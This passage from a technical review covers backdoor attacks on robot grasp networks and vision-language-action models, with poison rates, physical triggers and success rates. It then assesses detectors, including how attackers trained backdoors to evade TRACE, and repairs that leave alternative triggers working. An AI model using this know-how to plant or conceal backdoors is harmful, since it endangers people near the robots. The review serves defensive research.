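A grasp network chooses a point, and ordinary software controls the movement. Other robots use neural networks to plan the task or to produce the movements directly, and researchers have tested backdoors in several of these systems on real arms. Wang, Pan and colleagues attacked a system with a separate planner and vision model. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on vision-language-action models and adds a new one. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the same type of model that uses far fewer poisoned demonstrations. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* covers policies that are each trained for a single factory task.

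| Study | What the attacker changed | Trigger | Intended effect | Attack success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrojanRobot* | An extra module, with no change to the policy's training data | A yellow CD, a blue block or a textured pen | Swap or replace the objects named in the task, or leave everything in place | Averages of 17% to 56%, from 18 tasks in three runs |
| *AttackVLA* | 4% of the demonstrations | A blue cube and a code word in the instruction | Move a different object from the one requested | 50%, from 200 trials |
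| *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* | Five demonstrations, a tenth of the total | Ordinary objects from the workspace | Drop or misplace a part | 36 of 40 |
| Huang and colleagues | Two demonstrations per task, about 1%, and the training procedure | A blue cup | Put the cup on a plate | 46 of 80 |

#### A hidden module between planner and camera

In *TrojanRobot*, a language model breaks the user's request into steps, a vision model finds the objects named in those steps, and ordinary software moves the arm. The attacker is a supplier who builds the whole system and adds a module between the language model and the vision model. This module passes on the list of objects unchanged unless it detects the trigger. It then alters the list, so that an order to move a knife to some fruit could become an order to move the knife to a person.

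Wang, Pan and colleagues built two versions of the module. For one, they trained the small vision-language model mentioned above on 270 photographs. For the other, they gave GPT-4o, a large commercial model, hidden written instructions to look for a certain object. GPT-4o can already recognise a blue block, so this second version follows its instructions without relying on a shortcut learned from poisoned data. It shows that an object on a table can activate hidden behaviour in a real robot, but not that a dataset contains features that would do so.

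The trained version changed the order of the objects, as intended, in 17% of physical tests on average. The version with hidden instructions did so in 35%. It substituted an object of the attacker's choice in 44% and left the objects in place in 56%. These averages cover four vision models, and results varied widely between them. Substitution worked in 83% of tests with one model and never with another.

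Much of this variation comes from how well the robot works without a backdoor. Without one, it completed between 31% and 89% of the tasks, depending on the vision model. A system that can't find the requested objects can't reliably find the attacker's choice either. Four of the 18 tasks also name only one object, such as a light to turn off, so there is nothing to swap, and even a perfect module could have swapped objects in only 78% of the tasks.

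The result for leaving objects in place may be too high for the same reason. A robot may also leave objects in place because of an ordinary failure, and Wang, Pan and colleagues do not report how often this happened without the trigger.

The module sometimes responded to the wrong object as well. GPT-4o mistook a blue bin and a blue umbrella for the blue block, which may explain why the robot's average success on ordinary tasks fell from 59% to 50% with the blue-block version of the backdoor. An owner could notice this drop, but the yellow CD and textured pen versions left ordinary performance unchanged.

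#### A cube and a code word

In the physical tests of *AttackVLA*, the user told a seven-joint arm to put a blue cup on a plate. If a blue cube was on the table and the instruction contained the word "magic", one network was supposed to make the arm put a piece of fried chicken in a bin, and a second network was supposed to make it put the chicken on the plate. On average, the networks carried out the attacker's task in 50% of trials with the triggers and the user's task in 60% of trials without them. *AttackVLA* says that "all evaluations" used 200 trials, but doesn't make clear whether this number applies to each attack or to all of them together.

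These trials do not show how well the cube would work alone, because it was in view when the arm received the code word. In simulation, the same type of model completed the attacker's task in 41.5% of trials with only a visual trigger, 55.0% with only the word and 48.2% with both.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also tried an earlier backdoor that makes the gripper open. With a visual trigger, it succeeded in 94% of simulated trials but only 20% on the real arm. Their own attack did about as well on the real arm as in simulation. Moving to a physical robot therefore seems to affect some attacks much more than others, though the physical and simulated tasks differed.

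#### Ordinary objects on an industrial workbench

The industrial arm study used two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. Each sorted screws by colour and put machine parts away, using a policy trained on demonstrations by a human operator. In the five poisoned demonstrations, an ordinary object lay at the edge of the workspace, and the arm made a mistake, such as dropping a screw while lifting it.

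Each combination of arm and task had ten trials with the trigger and ten without. The attack succeeded 9 times in each task on the FANUC, and 10 and 8 times on the xArm, for a total of 36 out of 40. Without the trigger, the arms completed the task in 37 of 40 trials. The attack's total is more informative than the differences between arms and tasks, which mean little because even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%.

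The study doesn't report how an unpoisoned policy behaves with the same objects on the bench. An unfamiliar object might disrupt any policy trained on a small number of demonstrations. But the resulting errors would probably vary, and the arm would be less likely to fail in the intended way in nine out of ten trials.

#### Two poisoned demonstrations per task

Huang and colleagues trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, for four tasks on a six-joint arm. For each task, they used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. For example, if the user asked the arm to put a toy apple in a bowl and there was a blue cup on the table, the arm was supposed to put the cup on a white plate.

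With the cup present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the user's task in 72. Without the cup, it failed the user's task in 32 of 80. Disrupting the user's task was therefore much easier than making the arm complete the attacker's. Ordinary performance hardly changed, with 48 successes in 80 trials for the poisoned model and 50 in 80 for a clean one.

These results depend on a stronger attacker than the one in the grasping experiments. Huang and colleagues had full access to the model and changed the training procedure so that the many clean demonstrations would not outweigh the few poisoned ones. A dishonest labeller or volunteer could supply two bad demonstrations but could not normally change how the owner trains the model. The experiment shows what a malicious supplier of trained models could do, but is weaker evidence about the danger of a slightly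 contaminated dataset.

Only the simulated experiments tested clean models with the trigger object in view, the kind of control missing from the cube experiment. These models never completed the attacker's task, so the object alone didn't cause the redirection. In the main comparison of attacks, they still failed the user's task in 5.8% to 32.3% of trials on average, depending on the model.

Another physical study, *When Attention Betrays*, uses a much higher poison rate of 30%. Its triggers are a red bottle cap, a circular block and a checkerboard image, and its tasks include grasping a drinks can and shaking hands. This study and the industrial one show that physical triggers can be quite ordinary, but these studies differ in too many ways to show how the poison rate affects a real robot.

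### Do these models depend mainly on vision?

*FlowHijack* describes vision-language-action models as "vision-dominant". In its preliminary studies, small changes to the wording of an instruction were weaker triggers than changes to the scene. This agrees with the accidental shortcuts described earlier, where robots followed the camera angle and ignored the instruction. If this is generally true, someone who can put an object in front of the camera can influence the robot more effectively than someone who can slightly change its instructions.

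The results from *AttackVLA* limit how far this conclusion applies. Averaged over three models in simulation, a trigger in the text worked in 66.7% of trials, a visual trigger in 46.2%, and both together in 58.4%. The two papers tested different kinds of text, which may explain the disagreement. A model may be insensitive to slight changes in phrasing but easily learn to respond to an odd word that appears only in poisoned demonstrations. Such a word is predictive and easy to detect, like a good visual shortcut.

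Physical access also affects which trigger is more practical. An attacker may be able to leave an object on a workbench but be unable to change what the user types. In that case, a visual trigger could be more dangerous than a code word, even if the code word works more often in tests.

### A salient feature and a sequence of actions

Like grasp networks, these other policies rely on easily learned visual features. The clearest evidence comes from simulated tests in *FlowHijack*, which adapted an earlier attack, BadVLA, to the model π0. When the trigger was a plain white block added to the image, the robot failed its task in 95% to 100% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. It failed in only 11% to 69% when the trigger was an ordinary object in an unusual state, such as an upside-down cup.

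The new method in *FlowHijack* made the subtler triggers work more often, but it requires the attacker to control the training procedure. In one set of simulated tests, the robot failed more than 95% of the time when the cup was upside down, whether the cup was half or twice its original size. It failed only about 10% of the time when the cup was upright or on its side. A sufficiently capable attacker can therefore use a feature that doesn't stand out much as a trigger.

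Unlike a grasp network, which chooses a point once, a vision-language-action model keeps choosing new actions as the scene changes. Huang and colleagues' arm received 20 action commands per second. Each movement changes the next camera image, and the gripper may hide or move the trigger object before the attack is complete.

Errors can therefore accumulate across stages. If the attacker's task has five stages, and the robot completes each one 90% of the time when it has completed those before it, it will finish the whole task only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

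Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with two earlier ones in simulation, dividing the attacker's task into five stages: approaching the trigger object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stable on a plate. The robot almost always approached the object with all three attacks, but the two earlier attacks mostly failed at later stages. For one model, the share of trials that completed each stage fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and releasing with one earlier attack, and by 45.0 points between releasing and stable placement with the other. With the new attack, the robot reached the release stage in 90.2% of trials and completed the whole task in 86.4%.

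The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier attacks, because Huang and colleagues limited them to 1% poisoned data and adapted them to new models. *AttackVLA*, which introduced one of these attacks, had used 4%. The pattern across the stages still shows that attracting the robot to an object takes much less training than making it finish a new task.

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail avoids most of this difficulty. In the industrial study, the attack only has to make the arm open its gripper at the wrong moment, which takes one short change in an otherwise normal movement. An industrial controller may still stop the arm if that change exceeds its limits on speed, force or joint position. A backdoor in a grasp network avoids this problem because the robot's usual software plans the movement.

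The reported success rates therefore can't be used to rank these systems by danger. Gripping a marked cube, dropping a screw and carrying a cup to a plate are different tasks, and even the easiest could injure someone whose hand was nearby.

### Attacks and accidents outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a backdoor attack on a robot outside a laboratory. Li and colleagues introduce the subject with three accidents involving industrial robots, one in Germany in 2015, one in South Korea in 2023 and one in China. These accidents show that a robot near people can cause serious harm when something goes wrong, but Li and colleagues don't suggest that anyone had tampered with the robots. They also say that the vision systems involved typically used inflexible conventional methods, not the kind of learned grasp network that their attack targets.

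## Why are triggers hard to detect in cluttered images with many kinds of object?

The owner of a grasping robot could look for a backdoor in the training data, the trained network, or the camera images, and researchers have built detectors for all three. Most of this work concerns networks that sort whole images into classes, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). A grasp network has no classes, and a cluttered table holds many things that resemble a trigger. Detection also has a more general limit, which applies even to a classifier that looks at one object at a time.

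### Why every detector needs an assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that nobody can detect backdoors in general. The usual approach treats poisoned examples as outliers. This works reliably when we know roughly how the clean data are distributed, but nobody has such a description for photographs. An unusual group of training images may therefore be an attack or just a rare kind of picture.

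In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. A network trained on these pictures then tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat appeared on them. Every altered training picture kept its correct label, so checking the labels would not reveal the trigger.

In another, they did not change the training data. Training on ImageNet's ordinary pictures of tennis balls had already made the network so responsive to the balls that adding one to another picture could change the prediction to "tennis ball". By most definitions, the ball is a backdoor trigger, although no one planted it.

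Suppose one person pastes hats onto photographs of cats to plant a backdoor, and another honestly collects photographs of cats in hats and ends up with the same images and labels. A program that receives only the data must classify both datasets the same way, so it will either miss the attack or flag the honest collection.

Someone who knows the task might still detect a trigger. A person can tell that a gripper has nothing to hold on a square of coloured paper lying flat on a table, regardless of its label, but this knowledge comes from outside the dataset.

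Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one needs, and give a way in which each can fail:

- Some defences need poisoned and clean examples to look different inside the network. Attackers who know this have designed backdoors that avoid the difference.
- Others need the trigger to have a certain form, such as being small. The hat does not fit.
- A third group needs poisoned examples to be of no help in learning the clean ones. Poisoned examples with correct labels can help.
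- Defences that come with a mathematical guarantee need the useful natural features to appear in more images than the attacker can alter. Many useful features are rare.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, let g(k) be the network's average output on images with a certain feature, after training on exactly k other images that have it. In their experiments, the output is the margin by which the network prefers an image's given label to the alternatives. The strength of the feature is then

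s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If the average margin is 1.0 after training on 20 images with a red square and 1.2 after training on 21, the square's strength at 20 is 0.2. One more image with grass would usually change the margin on grassy images by far less.

The assumption covers only features that appear in the same number of images as the trigger, p. At a single point, such as k = p/2, the trigger must be stronger than each of them by some fixed amount. The reasoning is that a backdoor works only if g is low when no training image has the trigger and high when p images have it, so g must climb steeply somewhere in between. If g climbed more steeply for another feature, that feature would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for picking out the attacker's.

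To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, usually half. For each image, they fitted a formula that predicts the network's output from which other images were in the training set. They then searched for the group of images that most strengthened one another's labels. An exact search would take too long, so they ran an approximate one many times and scored each image by how often it appeared in the group. They removed the highest-scoring tenth of the images (a fifth in one experiment) and trained a new network on the rest.

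The table shows how often the retrained networks classified images correctly when the trigger was present, so a high figure means the backdoor is gone. Inverse self-paced learning is a defence from the third group above.

| Attack and poison rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
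| 2. Wrong labels, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3. Wrong labels, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5. Correct labels, distorted images, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6. Correct labels, distorted images, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7. Correct labels, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
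| 8. Correct labels, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method worked against all eight attacks but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six cases but left much of the last backdoor in place. Inverse self-paced learning may also suit SEMBA, whose poisoned images usually lowered accuracy on clean ones.

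The second attack shows a weakness in the new assumption. With 5% of the images poisoned, half of the dataset contained about 1,250 of them, enough for the networks to learn the trigger completely. Adding another poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero, and it separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. They could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, which a defender would not know.

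The same problem could easily arise in grasping, because Li and colleagues poisoned 5% or 25% of their images. The method also removes images even when nobody has tampered with them. In a clean set of tool photographs, the strongest feature might be a handle.

### Outliers within a class

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both group the training images by label, run each group through a trained network, and record the values in one of its last layers. Activation clustering divides each group's records into two clusters and flags a cluster that is unusually small or distinct. The spectral method finds the direction in which the records vary most and flags the images farthest along it. If someone has relabelled stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs, the speed-limit group should split into real speed-limit signs and the relabelled stop signs.

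Grasp images have no such labels to group by. If an auditor puts them all in one group, the largest differences will probably come from the objects, backgrounds and lighting. The auditor could instead treat every marked grasp as an example of one class, "good grasp", and compare the network's internal values at those points. Planted marks might then stand out, because they all lie on nearly identical squares.

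However, clutter makes the planted marks a smaller share of the total. At a poison rate of 5%, OCID's training set would have about 79 planted marks among roughly 64,000 ordinary ones, or 0.12%, while Cornell's would have about 40 among 4,400, or 0.9%. The ordinary marks in OCID also cover 31 classes of object, so dividing all the marks into two clusters would more likely separate boxes from bottles than patches from everything else. Looking for many small, tight clusters would have a better chance of isolating the patches.

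These methods are also unreliable in the settings they were designed for. In the first four experiments in the table, activation clustering changed accuracy on triggered images by less than one point.

### Searching a trained network for its trigger

Someone who downloads a finished network has no training data to check. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for this situation, tries to reconstruct the trigger. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe how it works. For each class, the program looks for a pattern p and a mask m that turn a clean image x into

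(1 − m) · x + m · p

and make the network assign images from other classes to this one. The search favours small masks. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the rest, the program reports a backdoor aimed at that class.

Yang and colleagues point out that natural features can distort this comparison. A class with a very distinctive feature may need only a small mask even in a clean network, which causes a false alarm. In a backdoored network, such a class can keep the real target from standing out. They use a few clean examples of each class to identify its normal features, then penalise the search for using them. An ordinary class should then have few features left that could make the network assign other images to it, while the attacker's class still has the trigger. They report that this improved several detectors on three image-classification datasets.

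Neural Cleanse could search a grasp network for a small patch that gets the highest grasp score in any image, but with no other classes to compare, it could not determine whether the patch is unusually small. Finding such a patch is also weak evidence of tampering, because Xie and colleagues computed patches that worked well against five unpoisoned networks. An auditor would need a set of clean grasp networks to learn how small or simple a patch normally has to be.

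#### Networks that output numbers

Gaze estimation raises a similar problem because the network outputs a direction rather than a class. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted Neural Cleanse to search for the attacker's target direction as well as the trigger. The adapted version had an AUC of 0.38 over four attacks, which is worse than guessing.

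Their detector, DRMGuard, needs no list of possible targets. It looks for a change to the input that makes the network give nearly the same output for every image, and reports a backdoor if that change is small enough. It also relies on the fact that, in backdoored gaze networks, the vectors of internal values for triggered images point in similar directions. *SecureGaze* (2025) develops the same approach and tests it on more models.

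An early version of the search often altered the eyes in the picture. This destroyed the information the network needs, so the outputs became alike even though the search had found no trigger. Du and colleagues corrected this by spreading the search over the whole image. Without the correction, DRMGuard flagged all ten clean models in one test. A search on a grasp network could make a similar mistake by drawing something that looks easy to grip.

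This approach faces two obstacles in grasping. First, a gaze backdoor produces the same direction every time, while the grasp chosen by a SEMBA-poisoned network moves with the patch. Second, Du and colleagues explain the internal regularity by noting that gaze networks do not pick a highest score, so every internal value affects the output. Grasping software picks the highest-scoring pixel, so a few internal values that respond to the patch might be enough for the backdoor to work.

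#### Networks that find objects

Object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object, are closer to grasp networks because they handle crowded scenes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced DistScan in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. An object detector first produces many rough predictions and then discards most of them. DistScan measures each class's share of the rough predictions on clean images and compares it with that class's share of the training data. Backdoor training tends to increase the difference between the two shares, even when the images contain no trigger.

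The table shows the share of models that this method and others classified correctly. Half of the models in each test were clean, so a program that called every model clean would score 50%.

| Method | Task | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| DistScan | Object detection | 97.0% on average |
| MIA | Object detection, two-stage networks only | 68.5% on average |
| ODSCAN | Object detection | 50% in every setting |
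| DRMGuard | Gaze and head direction, one attack | 70%, 85%, 95% and 100% on four datasets |
| SecureGaze | Gaze, five attacks | 92.5% and 94.5% on two datasets |

The figures for object detection are somewhat inflated, because the researchers set each method's threshold to the value that worked best on the models being tested. In a further test on 360 models with other attacks and network designs, DistScan's average AUC was 0.87.

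ODSCAN's failure is the most relevant result for grasping. Like Neural Cleanse, ODSCAN reconstructs triggers, but it narrows the search to local patches that turn one particular class into another. The attacks in this comparison affected the whole scene and had no such pair of classes, so ODSCAN classified every model as clean. It also assumes that the patch is one solid colour. SEMBA's nearly plain squares would fit that assumption, but SEMBA does not turn one class into another either.

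DistScan is hard to apply to grasp networks because it needs class frequencies. The nearest equivalent would be the share of pixels with a high grasp score, but that is a single number, and it would also change with the lighting, the camera and the number of objects on the table.

#### Networks that label every pixel

Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, has the output most like a grasp quality map. Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, write that defences for segmentation are scarce and mostly come from image classification. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports that six representative defences gave limited protection against its segmentation attacks.

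Brosch and Maag's method uses a mismatch between a network's layers. When a backdoor makes the final layer label a car as road, earlier layers often still contain evidence of the car. The method finds the pair of classes involved and corrects the affected pixels. A SEMBA trigger has no such pair. It also covers the pixels whose score it changes, so there is no hidden object to recover there.

### Testing images as they arrive

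STRIP, another standard method, tests each new image by blending it with several others. The prediction for an ordinary image should change from blend to blend. If it stays the same, something in the image, such as a trigger, is probably overriding the rest. The method assumes that each image has one prediction and that the trigger survives the blending.

An object detector makes many predictions for a cluttered scene, and some may change while others stay the same. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested STRIP against seven attacks on object detectors. STRIP's average AUC was 0.53 to 0.57, depending on the network and dataset, barely better than chance.

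For grasping, a program could check whether the best grasp stays in the same place in every blend. A trigger might keep the grasp in place, but so might an object that is very easy to grip. Depth images cause another problem. If a system records a depth hole as zero, blending it equally with a table 0.8 metres away gives 0.4 metres, which looks like a real measurement. Blending would then erase the hole that the test should detect.

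Zhang and colleagues' method, TRACE, changes the background and the objects separately. It first blends faint new backgrounds into the image. The network's confidence in ordinary objects varies with the background, but its confidence in a trigger hardly changes. To find triggers that hide objects, TRACE also pastes a familiar object, such as a stop sign, at many points in the image. If the network fails to recognise the sign near one spot, a trigger may be there.

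TRACE's average AUC was about 0.90 with YOLO, a fast one-pass object detector, and between 0.82 and 0.85 with two other designs. Its AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 on two standard datasets against the attack most like SEMBA, in which the network detects a nonexistent object where the trigger is.

An attacker who knew about TRACE could weaken it. When Zhang and colleagues trained backdoors specifically to evade TRACE, its AUC fell to about 0.6 in the most extreme case. The backdoors also became less effective, working on 58% to 73% of triggered images. Evading TRACE this way requires control over training, which Li and colleagues' attacker does not have.

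### What clutter adds

Zhang and colleagues found that networks recognise objects with a standard shape and uniform colour with high confidence against almost any background, just as they recognise triggers. They call these "natural backdoor objects". This property makes the stop sign useful to TRACE, but it can also cause false alarms. To avoid them, TRACE compares each suspicious object with reference pictures of its class and ignores it if they match. A class-agnostic grasp network does not output the object's class, so TRACE would have no way to select the right reference pictures. A workshop full of plain-coloured bins, caps and labels could therefore set off many false alarms.

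More objects also mean more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a program checks each object separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In images with seven objects, about the average in OCID, it raises at least one false alarm 1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 7% of the time.

Objects in a pile also hide parts of one another. A half-covered trigger no longer has the shape a program may look for. An ordinary blue box behind a bottle, meanwhile, may show only a small blue square. None of the detection studies above measures this effect, and covering part of the trigger could also weaken the attack.

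Li and colleagues describe their depth trigger, which leaves a hole in the depth image, as inconspicuous. Harmless shiny objects can leave holes too, so a program that flagged every hole would flag many of them. A program that flagged only neat square holes would do better on digital images, but it could miss the distorted holes that real triggers often leave.

Finally, clutter makes a drop in ordinary performance harder to notice. On OCID, poisoning lowered the five grasp networks' already low accuracy by 0.6 to 6.2 points. An owner could look for such a drop by testing a clean and a suspect network on separate sets of images. For a two-point drop to be twice its standard error, each set needs about 4,800 images if accuracy is near 60%, but only about 950 if it is near 95%. The OCID test set has about 177 images.

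### False alarms when poisoned images are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few images are poisoned. Suppose 50 images in a dataset of 10,000 are poisoned, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 5% of the clean images. It will flag 45 poisoned images and about 498 clean ones, so only about one in 12 flagged images is poisoned.

The result depends heavily on the poison rate:

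| Poisoned images in 10,000 | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 2,500 (25%) | 2,250 | 375 | 86% |

Li and colleagues used the two higher rates in their main experiments, so rarity would not make detection much harder there. Rarity would matter more if the attack also works with very few images, as their rough results at lower rates suggest.

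False alarms are often tolerable when screening training data. One person could look through 543 flagged images in a day, or the owner could discard them all and lose about 5% of the clean data. Either way, the five poisoned images that the detector missed would remain. False alarms are a bigger problem when a firm screens downloaded networks. *SecureGaze* wrongly flagged 3 of 20 clean models on one dataset and 2 of 20 on the other. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, the higher of these rates (15%) would produce about 15 false alarms for every backdoored network.

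### The case that SEMBA would be easy to find

Li and colleagues did not test their attack against any detector, so their published results show only that it works when no detector is used. They leave defences to future work and suggest, among other things, finding and removing suspicious data.

In some respects, the colour trigger looks easy to find. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is visible, and anyone browsing the poisoned OCID images would see blue squares on top of ordinary scenes. Because the researchers deleted the original grasp marks, a program might also find nearly all the poisoned images by listing those with a single mark. Clutter makes this check easier, because a single mark is far more unusual in OCID than in Cornell, where images average only about six.

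A program could also measure how much colour and depth vary inside each marked grasp. Real surfaces have shading, texture and sensor noise, while the planted squares contain only one or two exact values, which repeat across images. This check would work even if the attacker had kept the original marks. It would be less useful against a photographed object, such as the smartwatch in the robot tests, which is visible but does not look suspicious.

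An owner who has only the trained network can't run either check, but could place plain patches on clean test images, using all 16 combinations of extreme colour and depth. If one patch almost always gets the highest score, the network needs a closer look. This test would probably expose the triggers in the published experiments, though not a trigger with a complex pattern.

Experiments have shown that several older detectors perform badly on object detection and gaze estimation, and that newer ones designed for those tasks do much better. How the methods work suggests that similar difficulties apply to grasp networks. Researchers could test this by training 20 clean and 20 poisoned grasp networks on OCID, adapting one detector from each family, and repeating the test with fewer objects in each scene. They should include the simple count of marked grasps as a baseline, because a sophisticated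 detector is of little use against this attack unless it outperforms that count.

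## What protects a grasping robot, and how well has it been tested?

To stop a robot from acting on a trigger, its owner can clean the training data, repair the trained network, or check camera images and planned grasps while the robot works. Limits on the arm's speed and force give some protection whatever the network does. Researchers have tested several run-time defences on real robots, but the main evidence about repairing networks comes from image classifiers.

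### Cleaning the data before training

The surest way to avoid a planted trigger is to keep tampered images out of the training set. Provenance records can partly help. If a dataset's publisher lists a cryptographic hash for every file (a short code that changes whenever the file changes), anyone with a copy can check that its files haven't been altered since. This would expose a tampered copy of Jacquard, but not false labels that a dishonest labeller added before the publisher computed the hashes. To trace those, the owner needs a record of who labelled each image, so that finding one bad label lets them check the rest of that person's work.

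A label check that looks for visible objects without a marked grasp, as suggested earlier, should catch SEMBA images. Checking instead that every marked grasp lies on a visible object would probably miss most of them, because the patch usually sits on an object.

A second person can also re-mark a random sample of the training images. OCID's training set has about 1,587 images. If 79 of them (5%) carry a planted patch, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only three carry it, a sample needs about 1,000 images to have the same chance. Spot checks therefore work well at the poison rates in the main SEMBA experiments but poorly at the lowest rates.

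More varied data weakened accidental shortcuts in the experiments by Xing and colleagues, but a planted trigger is harder to counter this way. New clean images lower the poison rate, but they don't contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against its link with good grasps. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% would take four new clean images for every existing one, and in Li and colleagues' series that reduction lowered the averaged attack accuracy by only 6.5 points. If an owner already suspects a feature, a few correctly labelled examples of it should help more, such as flat blue squares on a table with no grasp marked on them. Li and colleagues tested none of these measures.

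Clean training data also does not protect against a supplier who tampers with the finished network. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write backdoors directly into the weights of vision-language models. An AI agent that inspected the weights flagged every backdoored model and no clean one. Weight inspection may therefore become a useful check on downloaded models, but the study covered only five models, none of them grasp networks.

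### Does removing the trigger remove the backdoor?

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that retraining a network against a known trigger can make that trigger harmless while leaving the backdoor open to other patterns. If the trigger is a blue square, for example, the owner would train the network a little further on images that contain the square and have correct labels.

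Their argument concerns the features that a classifier computes just before its final layer. Very different images can produce similar features. Let φ(x) be the list of features for image x. To find the effect of the trigger, they average φ over clean images, average it again over the same images with the trigger added, and subtract. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the backdoor direction:

d = (mean φ with trigger − mean φ without) / (length of this difference).

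The final layer has a set of weights for each class. After training on poisoned data, the weights for the attacker's class have a large component along the direction d, so shifting the features in that direction raises the class's score. If the component is 5 and the trigger shifts the features by 2, the score rises by 10. A repair may stop the original trigger from shifting the features without reducing the component along d, in which case another pattern that causes the same shift would still raise the score by 10.

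The paper presents this as a proof that alternative triggers must exist, but the argument depends on the assumptions that the trigger shifts most images in roughly the same direction and that other small pixel changes can produce a similar shift.

An experiment by Abad and colleagues supports the claim about direction. They moved the features of 100 clean images along d in steps. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

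They then looked for alternative triggers in two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, using three sets of small photographs and four kinds of planted trigger. For each photograph, they searched for slight changes across the whole picture that would both raise the score of the attacker's class and shift the features along d. Before any repair, the search succeeded on 63% to 100% of images, depending on the combination.

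The next step was to repair the networks and search again. One repair method, BAN, trains the network further while disturbing its internal units. Another, NAD, trains it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean network. The table shows how often each trigger made ResNet-18 predict the attacker's class on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
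|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern computed for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Training on the original trigger with correct labels gave a similar result for most of the backdoors. The original trigger's success rate fell to about chance, but alternative triggers often stayed highly effective. Training on the alternatives themselves did not solve the problem, since they still worked on 96% to 99% of images for the first three backdoors in the table.

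These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because small computed changes can also push an unpoisoned classifier towards a chosen class. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers had no effect on clean networks, but they don't report searching clean networks for alternative triggers. An ordinary search that ignored d also reached the attacker's class on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four backdoors, while changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. Some of the "alternative triggers" may therefore be adversarial examples that would exist without a backdoor. Running the same search on repaired networks and on networks that were clean from the start would show how much the backdoor contributes.

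The threat to a robot is also less direct. The search produced a different pattern for every photograph and needed access to the network, so an attacker couldn't simply print one and leave it on a table. The paper leaves finding patterns that work across many images to future research. It also doesn't cover grasp networks, although a similar direction in their features could produce a high grasp-quality score.

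An owner shouldn't trust a repair that has passed a test with only the original trigger. For a trigger patch like SEMBA's, the test should also vary the colour, size, depth and angle. An owner who has the training data can avoid much of this uncertainty by removing the poisoned images and retraining the network from scratch, provided that very few are missed.

### Repainting suspicious parts of the camera image

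A run-time defence can change a network's input without changing the network itself. *When Attention Betrays* introduces Bera, a defence of this kind for vision-language-action models. These models divide an image into small patches and represent each patch by a token, which is a list of numbers. Attention weights set how strongly each token affects the others. In the backdoored models studied in the paper, attention in the early layers changed little when the trigger was present, but attention in the deeper layers shifted from the objects in the task to the trigger.

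Bera makes use of this in three steps:

1. It looks for unusual tokens. From successful runs without a trigger, it calculates the average token μ and a matrix Σ that describes how tokens normally vary. Each new token b then gets the score (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ). If a token were a single number, this would be its squared distance from the average in standard deviations, so a token three standard deviations away would score 9.
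2. It looks for tokens that receive unusually strong attention in the middle and later layers. Only tokens that are suspicious in both respects count as part of a trigger.
3. It hides the corresponding parts of the image, and a separately trained decoder repaints them from their surroundings. The robot's model then receives the repainted image.

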